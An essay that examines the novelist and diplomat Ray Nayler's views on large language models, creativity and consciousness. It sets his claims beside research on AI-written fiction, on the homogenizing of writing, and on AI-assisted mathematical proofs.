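# Ray Nayler on large language models and machine minds

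## How a novel about octopuses drew Nayler into the AI debate, 2022 to early 2023

Ray Nayler is a Canadian and American science fiction writer who spent much of his working life as a US diplomat. His first novel, *The Mountain in the Sea*, came out on 4 October 2022. It is about a species of octopus that may have developed a language, and one of its main characters is an android. Eight weeks later OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Within a few months people wanted to talk to Nayler about artificial intelligence, and he has discussed it ever since in interviews, podcasts and essays. He brings to the subject a background in literature and semiotics (the study of signs) and about two decades' experience abroad. Much of what he says is about how hard it is for one mind to understand another.

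### Career and books

Nayler was three when his family moved from Quebec to California, according to the biography in *Ray Nayler*, an April 2023 interview in the science fiction trade magazine Locus. A short profile at Books Order List, which is not a strong source, says he grew up in Fremont, on the edge of Silicon Valley, and that his mother was a hardware engineer. He studied modern literature at the University of California, Santa Cruz, where semiotics dominated the teaching. In a 2023 interview with the philosophy site Blue Labyrinths, he recalled finishing Kaja Silverman's *The Subject of Semiotics* and walking around downtown Santa Cruz feeling as if he were on drugs.

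In 2003 he joined the Peace Corps and went to Turkmenistan. He then worked in educational exchange in Russia, Central Asia and Afghanistan. He entered the Foreign Service in 2010. He told Andrew Liptak in *Learning the language*, a conversation held in 2024 and published in 2026, that the US ambassador to Tajikistan, his hiking companion, had more or less ordered him to sit the exam. His first post was in Ho Chi Minh City, as environment, science, technology and health officer. There he worked on conservation in the Con Dao archipelago and started a "Save the Dugong" campaign, on the theory that people will care about a whole sea if they first care about one appealing animal in it. He says he picked the octopus for his novel partly for the same reason. After Kyrgyzstan, Azerbaijan and Kosovo, he returned to the United States in 2022 to advise the government on marine protected areas. In 2023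 he took up a residency in science and technology policy at George Washington University.

Nayler's work as a diplomat left him with a low opinion of how well people communicate. He gave Liptak the example of an American who says he doesn't get along very well with his mother. Another American would think he was being open about himself, but a Turkmen listener would think he was a bad person who didn't grasp the basics of family loyalty and shouldn't be trusted. Even with an accurate translation, the Turkmen listener understands something the speaker didn't mean.

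Nayler published three more books after his first. *The Tusks of Extinction* (2024), a novella about resurrected mammoths that have no elders to teach them how to be mammoths, won a Hugo Award. *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2025) is a thriller about AI and authoritarian rule, and *Palaces of the Crow* (2026) follows four teenagers who survive the Second World War with the help of a flock of crows. He also wrote an essay on AI and mediocrity for TIME in November 2023.

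### The novel

In *The Mountain in the Sea*, DIANIMA, a transnational technology company best known for its AI, has bought the Con Dao islands, removed the inhabitants and closed them off. It brings in a marine biologist, Dr. Ha Nguyen, to study the octopuses. She works with Evrim, the world's first and perhaps last android, who cannot forget anything, and Altantsetseg, a war veteran who guards the island with drones. The company's leading scientist wants to create a mind free of human limitations. In a second plot, Eiko is a slave on the *Sea Wolf*, a fishing ship commanded by a corporate AI that hunts for the protein left in an overfished sea. In a third, a hacker named Rustem takes a job breaking into the most complicated mind he has ever encountered.

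Nayler wrote the book between 2019 and late 2020, so it was not a response to ChatGPT. In *Ray Nayler*, a February 2023 interview, he told the novelist Eliot Peper that the idea may have begun with a night dive off Con Dao, when a young cuttlefish seemed to be trying to communicate with him. He also thought that existing novels about first contact with aliens made communication far too easy.

Nayler based the octopus language on octopus biology. Joshua Glenn (2025), in *SEMIOPUNK (38)*, quotes a 2022 interview in which Nayler explained his method. He began with exaptation, the evolutionary process by which a body part that served one function comes to serve another (human speech uses organs for breathing and eating), and looked for something an octopus might reuse. Octopuses hunt with a display called the passing cloud, in which a dark patch moves across the skin like a shadow and startles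 the prey. Nayler supposed that a species with symbolic communication would write on its skin in the same way, and he took the basic symbols from things in its surroundings.

Nayler is careful with his term "symbolic communication", which means communication by signs whose meaning rests on shared convention, as words do, so that they can refer to things that are absent or imaginary. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and it doesn't require language. Nayler avoids using "sentient" to describe what is special about the octopuses in his book because, as he pointed out to Locus, ordinary octopuses are already sentient. The distinction also matters for machines, since a program could in principle use symbolic communication without feeling anything.

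### Language models and biosemiotics

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. After "an octopus has eight", a decent model gives "arms" a high probability, "legs" a lower one and unrelated words almost none. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that token slightly more likely. To produce text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs again.

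A model with only this training may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies, until it follows instructions. ChatGPT was built on a model of this kind. People who agree on all of this still disagree sharply about what a model has to learn to predict well.

Biosemiotics, the field Nayler reads most eagerly, is the study of life as the sending and interpreting of signs, from cells to human language. Nayler told Blue Labyrinths that the main influence on his thought is the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, followed by the Danish biologist Jesper Hoffmeyer, whom he called in a way the father of the field. Peirce held that a sign always involves three things: the sign itself, the object it stands for, and an interpretant, which is the effect the sign has on whoever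 or whatever reads it. In one of Nayler's examples, a bacterium swims toward sugar. The molecules touching the cell are the sign, the richer food further on is the object, and the change in swimming is the interpretant. Biosemioticians mean this literally, and they think human language grew out of the same activity. A fox that places a paw is already acting toward a situation that does not exist yet, and people can go further by using words to discuss futures and pasts that never exist.

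Nayler concludes from this that, for him to be alive and typing, living tissue must have sent, received and interpreted information without a break for 3.7 billion years. He told Peper this was "simply a fact". Part of that is true, since every living cell descends from earlier living cells, and signals passed within and between them all along. But a biochemist can describe how a bacterium swims in terms of receptors and reactions without using the word "interpret". Biosemiotics exists to defend the claim that cells interpret information, so that claim can't also be the evidence for it.

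If responding usefully to a signal is enough for interpretation, then thermostats and language models both interpret signals. Biosemioticians need some feature that cells have and thermostats lack. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, one of five thinkers whom Nayler listed as inspirations in New Books Network's *Ray Nayler, "The Mountain in the Sea" (MCD, 2022)*, looks for it in the work that living things do to keep themselves alive. On this view, a signal can matter to a cell because the cell can die. This gives readers who accept Deacon's answer a reason to treat a chatbot's words differently from an octopus's skin patterns, but those who reject it will find little in biosemiotics that counts against machine minds.

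### From octopuses to AI

Nayler says the public changed what his book was about. He told Blue Labyrinths that in October 2022 it was "entirely a book about octopuses", and disappointed readers wanted more octopus. By January, he said, it had become a book about artificial intelligence. His best evidence is a very favourable New Scientist review of three or four pages, which he says never mentioned the octopus.

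The early coverage partly bears him out. Slate ran its review on 3 October 2022 under the headline "Among the Octopuses". Ania Szremski, in *The Mountain in the Sea*, her review for 4Columns four days later, opened with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat and went straight on to the octopuses, who will kill the heroes if the heroes fail to understand them. (Nagel's question is the usual way into the idea of consciousness: a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature.)

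But reviewers noticed the novel's artificial minds from the start. In July 2022, Kirkus Reviews (2022) described the book as less an adventure than a meditation on consciousness and picked out the company scientist's ambition to build a mind. Darryl Oliver (2022), writing on 2 December, listed the androids before the octopuses. ChatGPT had come out only two days earlier, too recently to explain his choice. The octopuses still drew attention in the new year, when the Guardian headlined its review of 18 February 2023 "how to speak octopus". The emphasis probably did move from octopuses to artificial minds, but the switch was less clean than Nayler remembers.

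The bookshop City Lights reprints some lines from the New Scientist review and credits them to "Phillip Ball". The reviewer admits to never having quite grasped the hard problem of consciousness, the puzzle of why physical processes come with any experience at all, until reading the novel. The British publisher, Orion Books, prints a slightly longer extract. Neither extract mentions octopuses or AI, but publishers choose such lines for their praise, so they can't establish what the full review of several pages left out. They do show that the reviewer was interested in consciousness, a theme that connects the octopuses and the android.

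### Neither scared nor hopeful

Peper began his question about AI with the *Sea Wolf*. He observed that people usually imagine automation as machines doing the drudgery so that humans don't have to, but on Nayler's ship the machine commands while human slaves do the drudgery. He asked what scared Nayler about where technology was going and what gave him hope.

Nayler began by saying that humans are the technological animal, and have been shaping tools and being shaped by them since someone first picked up a rock. He quoted the French theorist Paul Virilio's remark that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck. Nayler added that whoever invents the ship also peoples the Pacific islands, writes the *Odyssey*, carries colonialism and the slave trade across the Atlantic, wipes out the dodo and turns millions of people into sailors. Nobody could have predicted all this from the first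 boat. He concluded that people can foresee a technology's consequences in the near term, or the medium term at best, but no further.

So when asked about AI, he answered, "I'm not scared of AI or hopeful." He compared the question to asking whether fear or hope made sense at the arrival of the printing press or the first alphabet. He said that people keep inventing things that are "immediately beyond their control", and that only the most arrogant would expect to control, predict or describe the world that results. That would be like a hunter on the Eurasian steppe 30,000 years ago describing the politics of Caribbean pirate crews. He added that he was not recommending passivity, because people need better thinking about the future to limit the damage to society and to personal freedom in the short and medium term.

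Nayler's two statements are consistent if people can limit particular harms from an invention without controlling everything it leads to. Virilio's example of the ship suggests that they can. Shipwreck was a foreseeable result of ships, and people reduced it with lighthouses, lifeboats and limits on cargo. They did so without foreseeing the slave trade or the *Odyssey*, and without controlling seafaring as a whole. Limiting a particular harm takes much less knowledge than directing a civilisation, so people could still do something about an invention next year even if it escapes control immediately.

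Nayler's arguments are weaker when a near-term decision has permanent results. The extinction of the dodo, which is on his own list, was a long-run consequence of sailing, and once the last birds were in danger, people could predict that there would be no more dodos. Someone who worries that AI could kill everyone, or fix one group in power for good, is claiming that certain losses can't be reversed, which doesn't require knowing the politics of the far future in detail. Nayler's argument about pirates works against detailed forecasts but doesn't answer that worry.

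Nayler's view also faces an older puzzle, which philosophers call cluelessness. If nobody can know what AI will lead to in two hundred years, nobody can know what a rule made today to restrain it will lead to either, and the unknown effects might be far larger than the known ones. Nayler could sensibly reply that unknowable effects give no reason to lean either way, so people should act on what they can see, but that reply needs an argument he did not offer. He also never said how long the medium term lasts, and most of what his view implies in practice depends on it.

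His analogy is weaker than his conclusion. An alphabet does nothing until somebody writes with it, whereas the AI on the *Sea Wolf* gives orders, which is what Peper had asked about. People also ordinarily feel fear and hope about things they cannot predict, so unpredictability is an odd reason to set those feelings aside. Perhaps he only meant that a single feeling is a poor way to judge a technology with so many consequences, and his list of ships does support that.

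### Predicting and predicating

If long-range prediction is hopeless, "future-oriented thinking" has to be something else, and Nayler proposes what novelists do. In the same interview he complained that the label "science fiction" makes people think its authors are trying to predict the future, when they are "predicating, not predicting". He uses the verb to mean basing one thing on another. The novelist supposes one difference from the present world and works out what would follow, whereas someone making a prediction asserts that something will happen and is wrong if it doesn't.

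His example is Philip K. Dick's story "Roog", which supposes that garbage men are aliens and that only dogs know it. That would explain why dogs bark at them. A predication like this can't be called a failed forecast, but it can be criticized if its consequences don't follow from what it supposes. The supposed difference doesn't have to involve technology. Nayler told Blue Labyrinths that the future in *The Mountain in the Sea*, where nation states have lost their place, is best thought of as an alternate history of the future. He says such a story makes readers look at the invented world and ask why their own is the way it is.

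Governments already pay for this kind of thinking. An article in Big Issue reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence hired two writers to produce eight stories about technology and war over the next twenty years, that the French army set up a "Red Team" of science fiction writers in 2019, and that the Canadian army commissioned a novel-length scenario in 2005 about a city insurgency with drones and mobile phones. The article defends the practice by arguing that broad trends are often visible even when details are not, which Nayler would not grant for the long run. It names writers who got things right, such as Arthur C. Clarke on communications satellites, but doesn't count those who got things wrong. Ed Finn (2025), in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, relies less on accuracy, arguing that a good story lets people feel what living in a changed world might be like,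 and that this can improve public argument about policy whether or not that world arrives.

Nayler's own position on prediction is not entirely clear-cut. The Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page, *Ray Nayler*, lists a piece, apparently his, titled "Governments should use speculative fiction tools to predict the future". Editors often write headlines, so the word "predict" may not be his. Still, a government that uses fiction for planning will eventually have to make predictions. A ministry can commission fifty scenarios about AI but pay to prepare for perhaps three of them. To choose those three, it has to judge which are likely as well as which would be worst. Nayler's view allows for that judgement over a few years or decades, but predicating can't provide it.

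## The 2023 essay on language models and originality

Nayler told Peper that nobody could see far into AI's future. Nine months later, in *AI and the Rise of Mediocrity* (TIME, 27 November 2023), he wrote that AI programs will not produce the next great novel or painting, and that "they never will". He based this prediction on how the programs work.

It begins in a parking lot, where he found five cars of the same make, model, year and color as his own. He thinks that much of what people say and write is just as predictable. The rest goes roughly like this:

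1. ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney are not conscious, intelligent minds. They are models of language and images, built from human work "scraped and stolen from the internet".
2. They work by estimating which word most likely comes next in a sentence, or what color the next pixel should be.
3. They are therefore useful when people want something commonplace, such as a list, a bland essay, website filler or a serviceable logo.
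4. Creative work is not predictable. It depends on leaps in logic, on odd juxtapositions and on one person's experience, and it is about the "*least* predictable next word or pixel".
5. So the programs "cannot truly innovate". Whatever they make is a mash-up of what people made before, and they will never write a great novel.

Nayler also answers the claim that these tools extend creativity and can turn anyone into a writer or an artist. He says that using one doesn't make someone an artist any more than assembling an IKEA bookshelf makes them a carpenter, and that the result will only be serviceable. He is less afraid of machines replacing great artists than of companies finding that they can sell mediocre work instead.

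Nayler's account of pixels is not quite right. Most image generators of the time started from random noise and gradually removed it across the whole picture, guided by the user's text. The error doesn't weaken his argument much, because those programs also learn the statistics of existing pictures. The step to his conclusion is a bigger problem, because it assumes that a program trained to estimate likely words can only write likely ones.

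### Likely words and good words

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* opens on a bright cold day in April, when "the clocks were striking thirteen". Suppose a model that has never seen the novel has to choose the last word from only five options. The probabilities in the middle column are invented, and the other two columns follow from them.

| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
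|---|---|---|---|
| twelve | 70.6% | 50% | 36.2% |
| noon | 17.6% | 25% | 25.6% |
| three | 11.3% | 20% | 22.9% |
| thirteen | 0.5% | 4% | 10.2% |
| marmalade | 0.03% | 1% | 5.1% |

Since the program doesn't always take the top word, at the ordinary setting it would write "thirteen" about once in 25 tries. Users can also change a setting called temperature, $T$, which turns each probability $p_i$ into

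$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A low temperature favors the likely words even more, and a high one evens out the odds. At a temperature of 2, "thirteen" comes up about one time in ten.

So a model can write unlikely words, and Nayler's conclusion doesn't follow from his description of how it works. But turning up the temperature is a poor way to make its writing original. Between the second column and the third, "thirteen" became about two and a half times as likely, while "marmalade", which is nonsense here, became five times as likely. A real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of which would be nonsense at any given point, so at high temperatures the text soon becomes incoherent.

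The least predictable next word, taken literally, would be "marmalade". Orwell's "thirteen" is good because it is both surprising and right. Something is off about this ordinary spring day, and the rest of the book bears that out. Nayler presumably had this in mind, since he wrote of "counterintuitive juxtapositions", and a juxtaposition has to make some kind of sense to be worth making. The hard part of creative work is then telling "thirteen" from "marmalade", which neither a writer nor a machine can do by looking for low probability. Finding out whether a model can learn to tell them apart requires looking at what models write.

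How predictable a word is also depends on the model predicting it. A model trained on many copies of the novel would give "thirteen" a probability close to 100%, but that wouldn't make the sentence worse. A run of fairly likely words can also be unfamiliar as a whole. If each of twenty words had a probability of one half, the probability of all twenty would be about one in a million.

### Can prediction amount to understanding?

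Nayler's denial that the programs are intelligent rests on the same description: they only anticipate the next word. He also denies that they are conscious, but that is a separate claim. Training a system to predict the next word doesn't settle what it has to learn in order to do so. A model might have memorized the digits that follow "417 × 38 =", but there are far too many multiplication problems to memorize them all. If it gets the digits right for problems that appear nowhere in its training text, it has learned some method of multiplying. That is a long way from having a mind, but it shows that "it only predicts" is no reason to say that a system can't think.

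Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, had argued the opposite before ChatGPT came out. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), he writes that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". If nobody can name a test that a system with real understanding would pass and an imitator would fail, he sees no use in talking about fake understanding.

Agüera y Arcas's evidence comes from conversations with LaMDA, Google's chatbot at the time. In one, Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer and goes out, and Bob hides them under a sofa cushion. Agüera y Arcas asked where Alice would look first. LaMDA replied that she would look in the drawer, which requires distinguishing where Alice thinks the glasses are from where they really are. In another, he wrote that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and LaMDA replied that the bottle had broken.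 When he wrote that he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, LaMDA replied that the violin had broken. He notes that no web page had described these accidents, so LaMDA was not simply repeating one.

Agüera y Arcas uses the example of Helen Keller to answer the objection that words can't mean anything to a program that has never touched or seen what they refer to. Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote in 1929 about her own color scheme, in which pink was a baby's cheek and one kind of brown was rich earth. She had put it together from language and association, and he thinks LaMDA's associations are comparable. The comparison is imperfect, since Keller could feel the cheek and smell the earth.

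The conversations are anecdotes, as he admits, and puzzles like the one about Alice are common in writing about child psychology, so LaMDA might have learned the form of the answer there. The reasoning also has a gap, because two things can differ before anyone knows how to test for the difference. But this doesn't help Nayler much, because he asserts the difference and doesn't offer a test either.

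Nayler's best answer would be to accept that models understand whatever tests show they understand, and to base his argument instead on what he calls "the unique experience of the individual". Agüera y Arcas concedes most of what Nayler would need for this argument. He grants that LaMDA has no body, no preferences of its own and no past to remember, and that it is "bullshitting" when it names Crete as its favorite island. He takes the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who uses it to mean speaking without concern for whether what one says is true. Nayler could then argue that a novel is somebody's attempt to say something, and that a model, however well it writes, has nothing to say.

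This answer is about where a text comes from, so it gives no reason to expect the text itself to be mediocre. Agüera y Arcas points out that novelists, too, make things up for a living, and Nayler has written about octopuses without having experienced life as one.

### How readers rate AI fiction

Nayler predicted that AI would fill the world with "grindingly average texts". In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested a similar claim. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

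The trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference and anything lower favors the human writing. General readers leaned toward the AI writing, with an odds ratio of 1.82. The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 living authors. The team estimated that trained readers then judged the AI passage better written about 58% of the time, and general readers about 70%. The median cost was $81 per author.

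Nayler would have expected the trained readers' first verdict, and clichés explained part of it. But the extra training largely removed the clichés even though the models were still predicting the next word, so clichés can't be an unavoidable result of predicting words.

The experiment is much less informative about originality, because the task was imitation. Writers and models even received detailed instructions about what each passage should contain. A model that imitates Han Kang well has written good prose in a style she invented. Nayler says that models can't invent such a style, and nobody tested that claim. A 450-word passage is also weak evidence of whether a model can write a novel, which has to hold together for hundreds of pages. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that the models of the time couldn't do this unaided, though they expected later ones to manage it.

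In a closely related experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*) told 21 expert writers that they had preferred passages written by AI, then interviewed them. Many no longer trusted their own taste. Some decided that the value of writing lay more in the process and intention behind it than in the quality of the prose. This can sound like an excuse from people who have just learned that they preferred AI writing. That suspicion doesn't apply to Nayler, who had tied art to individual experience two years earlier.

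### Does AI make writing more alike?

Later research supports Nayler's worry about sameness more than his worry about quality. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarizes two results from 2024. Doshi and Hauser found that readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative, but the stories were more alike. Moon, Green and Kushlev found that each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as each GPT-4 essay.

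In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had stories written in relays. One contributor planned a story, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. In some relays every contributor was a different person, and in others each was a separate run of GPT-4 Turbo. Across all versions of the experiment, 333 people and the models produced 427 drafts and revisions, which 227 other people rated. The AI stories averaged 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the human ones 4.35. But human stories from the same prompt differed more in meaning, scoring 0.53 on a measure of this difference, compared with 0.19 for the AI stories. Two separate AI relays produced the same plot, about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

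The human contributors were online workers with 20 minutes at most, so 4.35 doesn't indicate what novelists can do. The difference in how the two groups revised is more informative. People often cut or transformed parts of the plot, while the model mostly paraphrased and elaborated what was already there. Agüera y Arcas had suggested that models would need self-criticism and revision to write anything long. In this experiment, two rounds of both barely changed the creativity ratings, though the model tested is now old.

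Li and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 0.5, which favors common words and could account for some of the sameness. But they cite earlier work in which AI texts remained less varied than human ones even when researchers changed such settings to encourage variety. When a human planned the story and AI did everything else, the stories became more varied and were rated no less creative.

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, let people use a newer model, GPT-5 Mini, however they liked. In two randomized trials, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote pitches for a camera, half of them with AI. The model's first full drafts were much alike, and many of the stories began with someone waking up. People then changed the drafts a lot, and the drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the finished texts. The finished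 texts were still significantly more alike than unaided writing in 19 of 28 comparisons. Offering a reward for originality clearly increased variety in the pitches, but not in the smaller story trial.

This trial is also a fair test of Nayler's comparison with an IKEA bookshelf. Of the people who wrote stories with AI, 91% asked for at least one complete draft. Most of them then kept either a lot of the model's wording or very little. The comparison suits those who kept a lot. It fits the others less well, because they used the draft as material for something of their own, and their stories were about as varied as those of people working alone.

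The amount of sameness depends on how people use the tools. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, compared 247 people who wrote essays alone, with comments from one model, or with comments from both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in different roles. The average similarity of their ideas was 0.735 for those writing alone, 0.748 with one model and 0.737 with two. The rise with one model was small but statistically significant. The assistants only offered short suggestions, which may be why the effect was so small. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), which covers 6,875 essays, found that AI made some features of the essays more alike and others more varied. AI reduced variety in depth of argument, but increased it when the prompts were more specific.

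Nayler also feared that there would be "fewer avenues for personal expression". In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy AI use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side, and heavy users more often said that the result was less creative and not in their own voice. They had chosen to rely on the model, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in the second part of the research, where they had three companies' models edit 86 student essays from 2021. All three moved the essays in the same direction and changed their meaning even when told to correct only the grammar.

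Nayler was right about what tends to happen when people accept what a model gives them, but he wrongly treated it as a fixed result of how the models work. Different prompts, a second model or a stubborn writer can undo much of it.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

The claim "cannot truly innovate" applies to more than art, and in 2026 mathematicians and AI models showed that it was false. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that the Riemann hypothesis is an idea from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, and that people had been trying to prove it for more than 160 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows. In *Lean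 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct and looked forward to work explaining "the new ideas in this proof".

MoveTheNeedle.news reports in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A defender of Nayler could say that the innovation was Alpöge's. It is harder to credit a person with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta report that most of them came from a single prompt.

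The defender could also call the proof a mash-up. In the same Quanta report, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But human proofs also build on earlier results, and the specialists who knew those results had not found this proof. If recombining old mathematics can settle the Riemann hypothesis, then calling something a mash-up doesn't show that it is unoriginal.

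None of this shows that a model can write a great novel. Riemann had already supplied the question, and Lean can check an answer without relying on anyone's taste, so a system can try a huge number of ideas and discard those that fail. Fiction has no such check. The closest substitute is people's ratings, and a model trained to please most raters may well drift toward the familiar. A proof can also succeed even if it is almost unreadable. Torres reports that written versions of this one ran to more than 250,000 pages. And a proof is equally true whoever found it, whereas Nayler thinks art depends on the person who made it.

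These differences leave his prediction about novels open, but they don't support it. He based it on the claim that models are generally unable to innovate, which turned out to be false. To keep saying "never", he would need a reason that applies to art but not to mathematics. The best candidate in the essay is individual experience, which he mentions in a single sentence.

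## Bodies, animals and the origin of consciousness, 2023 to 2026

Individual experience requires somebody to have it. Nayler gives his fullest account of how such a somebody could arise in Sentientism's *"The Mountain In The Sea" author Ray Nayler*, episode 242 of a podcast about which beings matter morally. It came out in early 2026. On its website, Sentientism lists the episode as newer than a New Year notice for a meetup on 25 January, and Sentientism's later posts include a notice for another meetup on 9 May. The year must be 2026, because the notes mention the Hugo Award that Nayler won in 2025. (He also says that his father was the hardware engineer and his mother was a nurse, which is better evidence than the Books Order List profile.)

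### From bacteria to crows

Nayler starts with a bacterium swimming toward sugar, in which he sees the first hint of consciousness, "an interpretive environmental awareness". Biologists have found that the gut bacterium *E. coli* swims straight for about a second, tumbles until it faces a random new direction, and swims again. Chemical changes to its receptors record how much sugar it met a few seconds ago. If there is more now, it tumbles less often, so it travels further toward sugar than away from it. The bacterium is therefore comparing the present with the past, though a toy robot could follow the same rule.

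Nayler says that animals that move in more complicated ways need a richer awareness of their surroundings. That awareness helps them navigate, natural selection favors better navigation, and the cycle repeats. His example is the wolf spider, which he says learns where its prey is going, gets there first and waits. The best laboratory evidence for planning in spiders comes from *Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders. Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson reported in 1997 that *Portia*, looking down from a platform at two routes, tended to choose the one that led to prey, even though it lost sight of the prey on the way.

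Social life then adds a second environment. "A crow lives in a flock. A flock lives in the forest," Nayler says, and a crow spends much of its effort dealing with other crows. Humans also live in large groups, which he thinks they can do because they are the least violent primates. He says chimpanzees on a ten-hour flight would tear each other apart, but crows would mostly arrive unharmed. His claim about humans understates their violence. The primatologist Richard Wrangham distinguishes losing one's temper, which humans do much less than chimpanzees, from planned attacks, which humans are very good at.

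The last step is self-awareness. Proprioception usually means the sense of where one's body is, but Nayler uses it for any sense of one's place in an environment, including a culture. He says all senses are proprioceptive in this way, because animals see and hear to find out where they are. An animal that makes choices has to take itself into account, and he thinks self-awareness is just this sense of place directed at the animal itself.

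Octopuses fit the third step badly. The notes for Many Minds (2023), a podcast on which Nayler appeared that June, describe them as clever but not known for being sociable. Nayler says complex consciousness can develop in many different ways. His view can therefore include octopuses, but it also means that social life is only one of several routes to complex consciousness.

A bigger difficulty is that the account doesn't explain feeling. Nayler says that consciousness arose in a "very natural and comprehensible way", but earlier in the same conversation he asks where the capacity for feeling, "a hereness", came from, and says that science is not close to an answer. The two views are consistent if the first is about awareness as an ability, meaning what an animal can detect, remember and use. Natural selection explains well why spiders that track their prey leave more offspring, but not why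 tracking prey feels like anything, which is the hard problem again.

### How much a creature can suffer

Nayler thinks there is something it is like to be a bacterium, but he doubts that it suffers or that its existence has much value to it. He says none of this is certain, but he suggests that beings with more consciousness can probably suffer more. So killing a bacterium is not the same as killing a bird, and killing a bird is not exactly the same as killing a human being.

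This seems to clash with his ethics. He says that ethics means acting as if other beings are as important as oneself, "because that's a fact". The philosopher Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration could reconcile the two, because it counts equal pains equally, whoever feels them, but allows that some creatures have more at stake than others. Nayler doesn't make this argument explicitly, though he comes close when he says the duty is to avoid unnecessary harm, since nobody can live without doing any harm. He likes Peirce's definition of a belief as an idea that a person is willing to act on, and says of factory farming that people who cage billions of animals because they are delicious have shown what they believe.

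The scale itself is less well supported. Planning and self-awareness may add kinds of suffering, such as dread, without making a burn hurt more. An animal that can't tell itself the pain will end might even suffer more. If so, an animal's ability to navigate is a poor guide to how much it can suffer, and a machine's intelligence would be too.

### The self as a conversation

In 2023 Nayler told Blue Labyrinths how he thinks a self works, cautioning that any such model is a simplification. An animal taking a step has to know where its limb was, where it is going, and how to shift its balance in between. He thinks human selves grew out of this ability. People reinterpret their past from the present, imagine who they might become, and revise each in light of the other. He calls the self a three-way conversation between past, present and future. This would explain why memory is so unreliable,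 since on his view it serves more to help people decide where to go next than to record what happened.

Evrim, the android who forgets nothing, can't take part in this conversation as humans do because, Nayler says, one party to it would be unable to change. He asks how an addict could imagine becoming a different person while constantly recalling, in detail, everything they had done to get the drug. He wanted readers to feel uneasy about who Evrim might become, and to notice how a created mind could differ from a human one.

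But people can reinterpret a record that never changes. Someone can reread an old diary at fifty and judge its author quite differently. Evrim could remember every theft exactly and still come to see the thief as ill, or as somebody it used to be. Nayler's example works better as a point about attention, because the addict's trouble is that the memories keep coming back, not that they are accurate.

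People with highly superior autobiographical memory, which the notes to Many Minds also mention, partly resemble Evrim. They can say what they did on almost any date going back decades. Some find this a burden, but they still have ordinary selves with plans and regrets. They are an imperfect test because their memories change too. Lawrence Patihis and colleagues found in 2013 that they were about as prone to false memories as anyone else.

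The model has another limit. Nayler also applies the triangle to nation states, which have a story about where they came from and where they are going but presumably don't feel anything. So the interaction of past, present and future can't be enough for consciousness, and keeping a diary and making plans wouldn't by themselves make a chatbot conscious.

### Talking to another species

Nayler told Liptak that differences in body, culture, environment and perception would make it nearly impossible to communicate with another intelligent species. He admired the film *Arrival*, in which a linguist learns to read an alien script, but thought that doing this in reality would be far harder. People forget how badly they communicate with their own families, he said. In his example, an American says he doesn't get along with his mother, and a Turkmen listener misunderstands him even when the translation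 is correct.

His second example comes from diplomacy. An American official wants to get down to business, but the host offers tea and asks whether the visitor is married. Nayler thinks this is closer to an investigation than to the ceremony Americans tend to take it for. The host is finding out who the visitor is, how they talk about others and how quickly they get angry, because a statement means little unless you know who made it. In the Sentientism interview, Nayler describes his current work at the National Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a round-the-clock line between Washington and Moscow meant to prevent misunderstandings.

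He also says there that two people with very different views give each other more information than two who agree. This sounds like the opposite of what he told Liptak. In information theory, a message to which the receiver gave probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. A remark you thought had an even chance of coming carries one bit, and a remark you gave one chance in a thousand carries about ten. But this measures surprise, and you need to know the language before the meaning of a remark can surprise you. The two sides must share enough to follow each other before their differences make a conversation worth having, and an octopus and a human might share too little, even if they have a great deal to tell each other.

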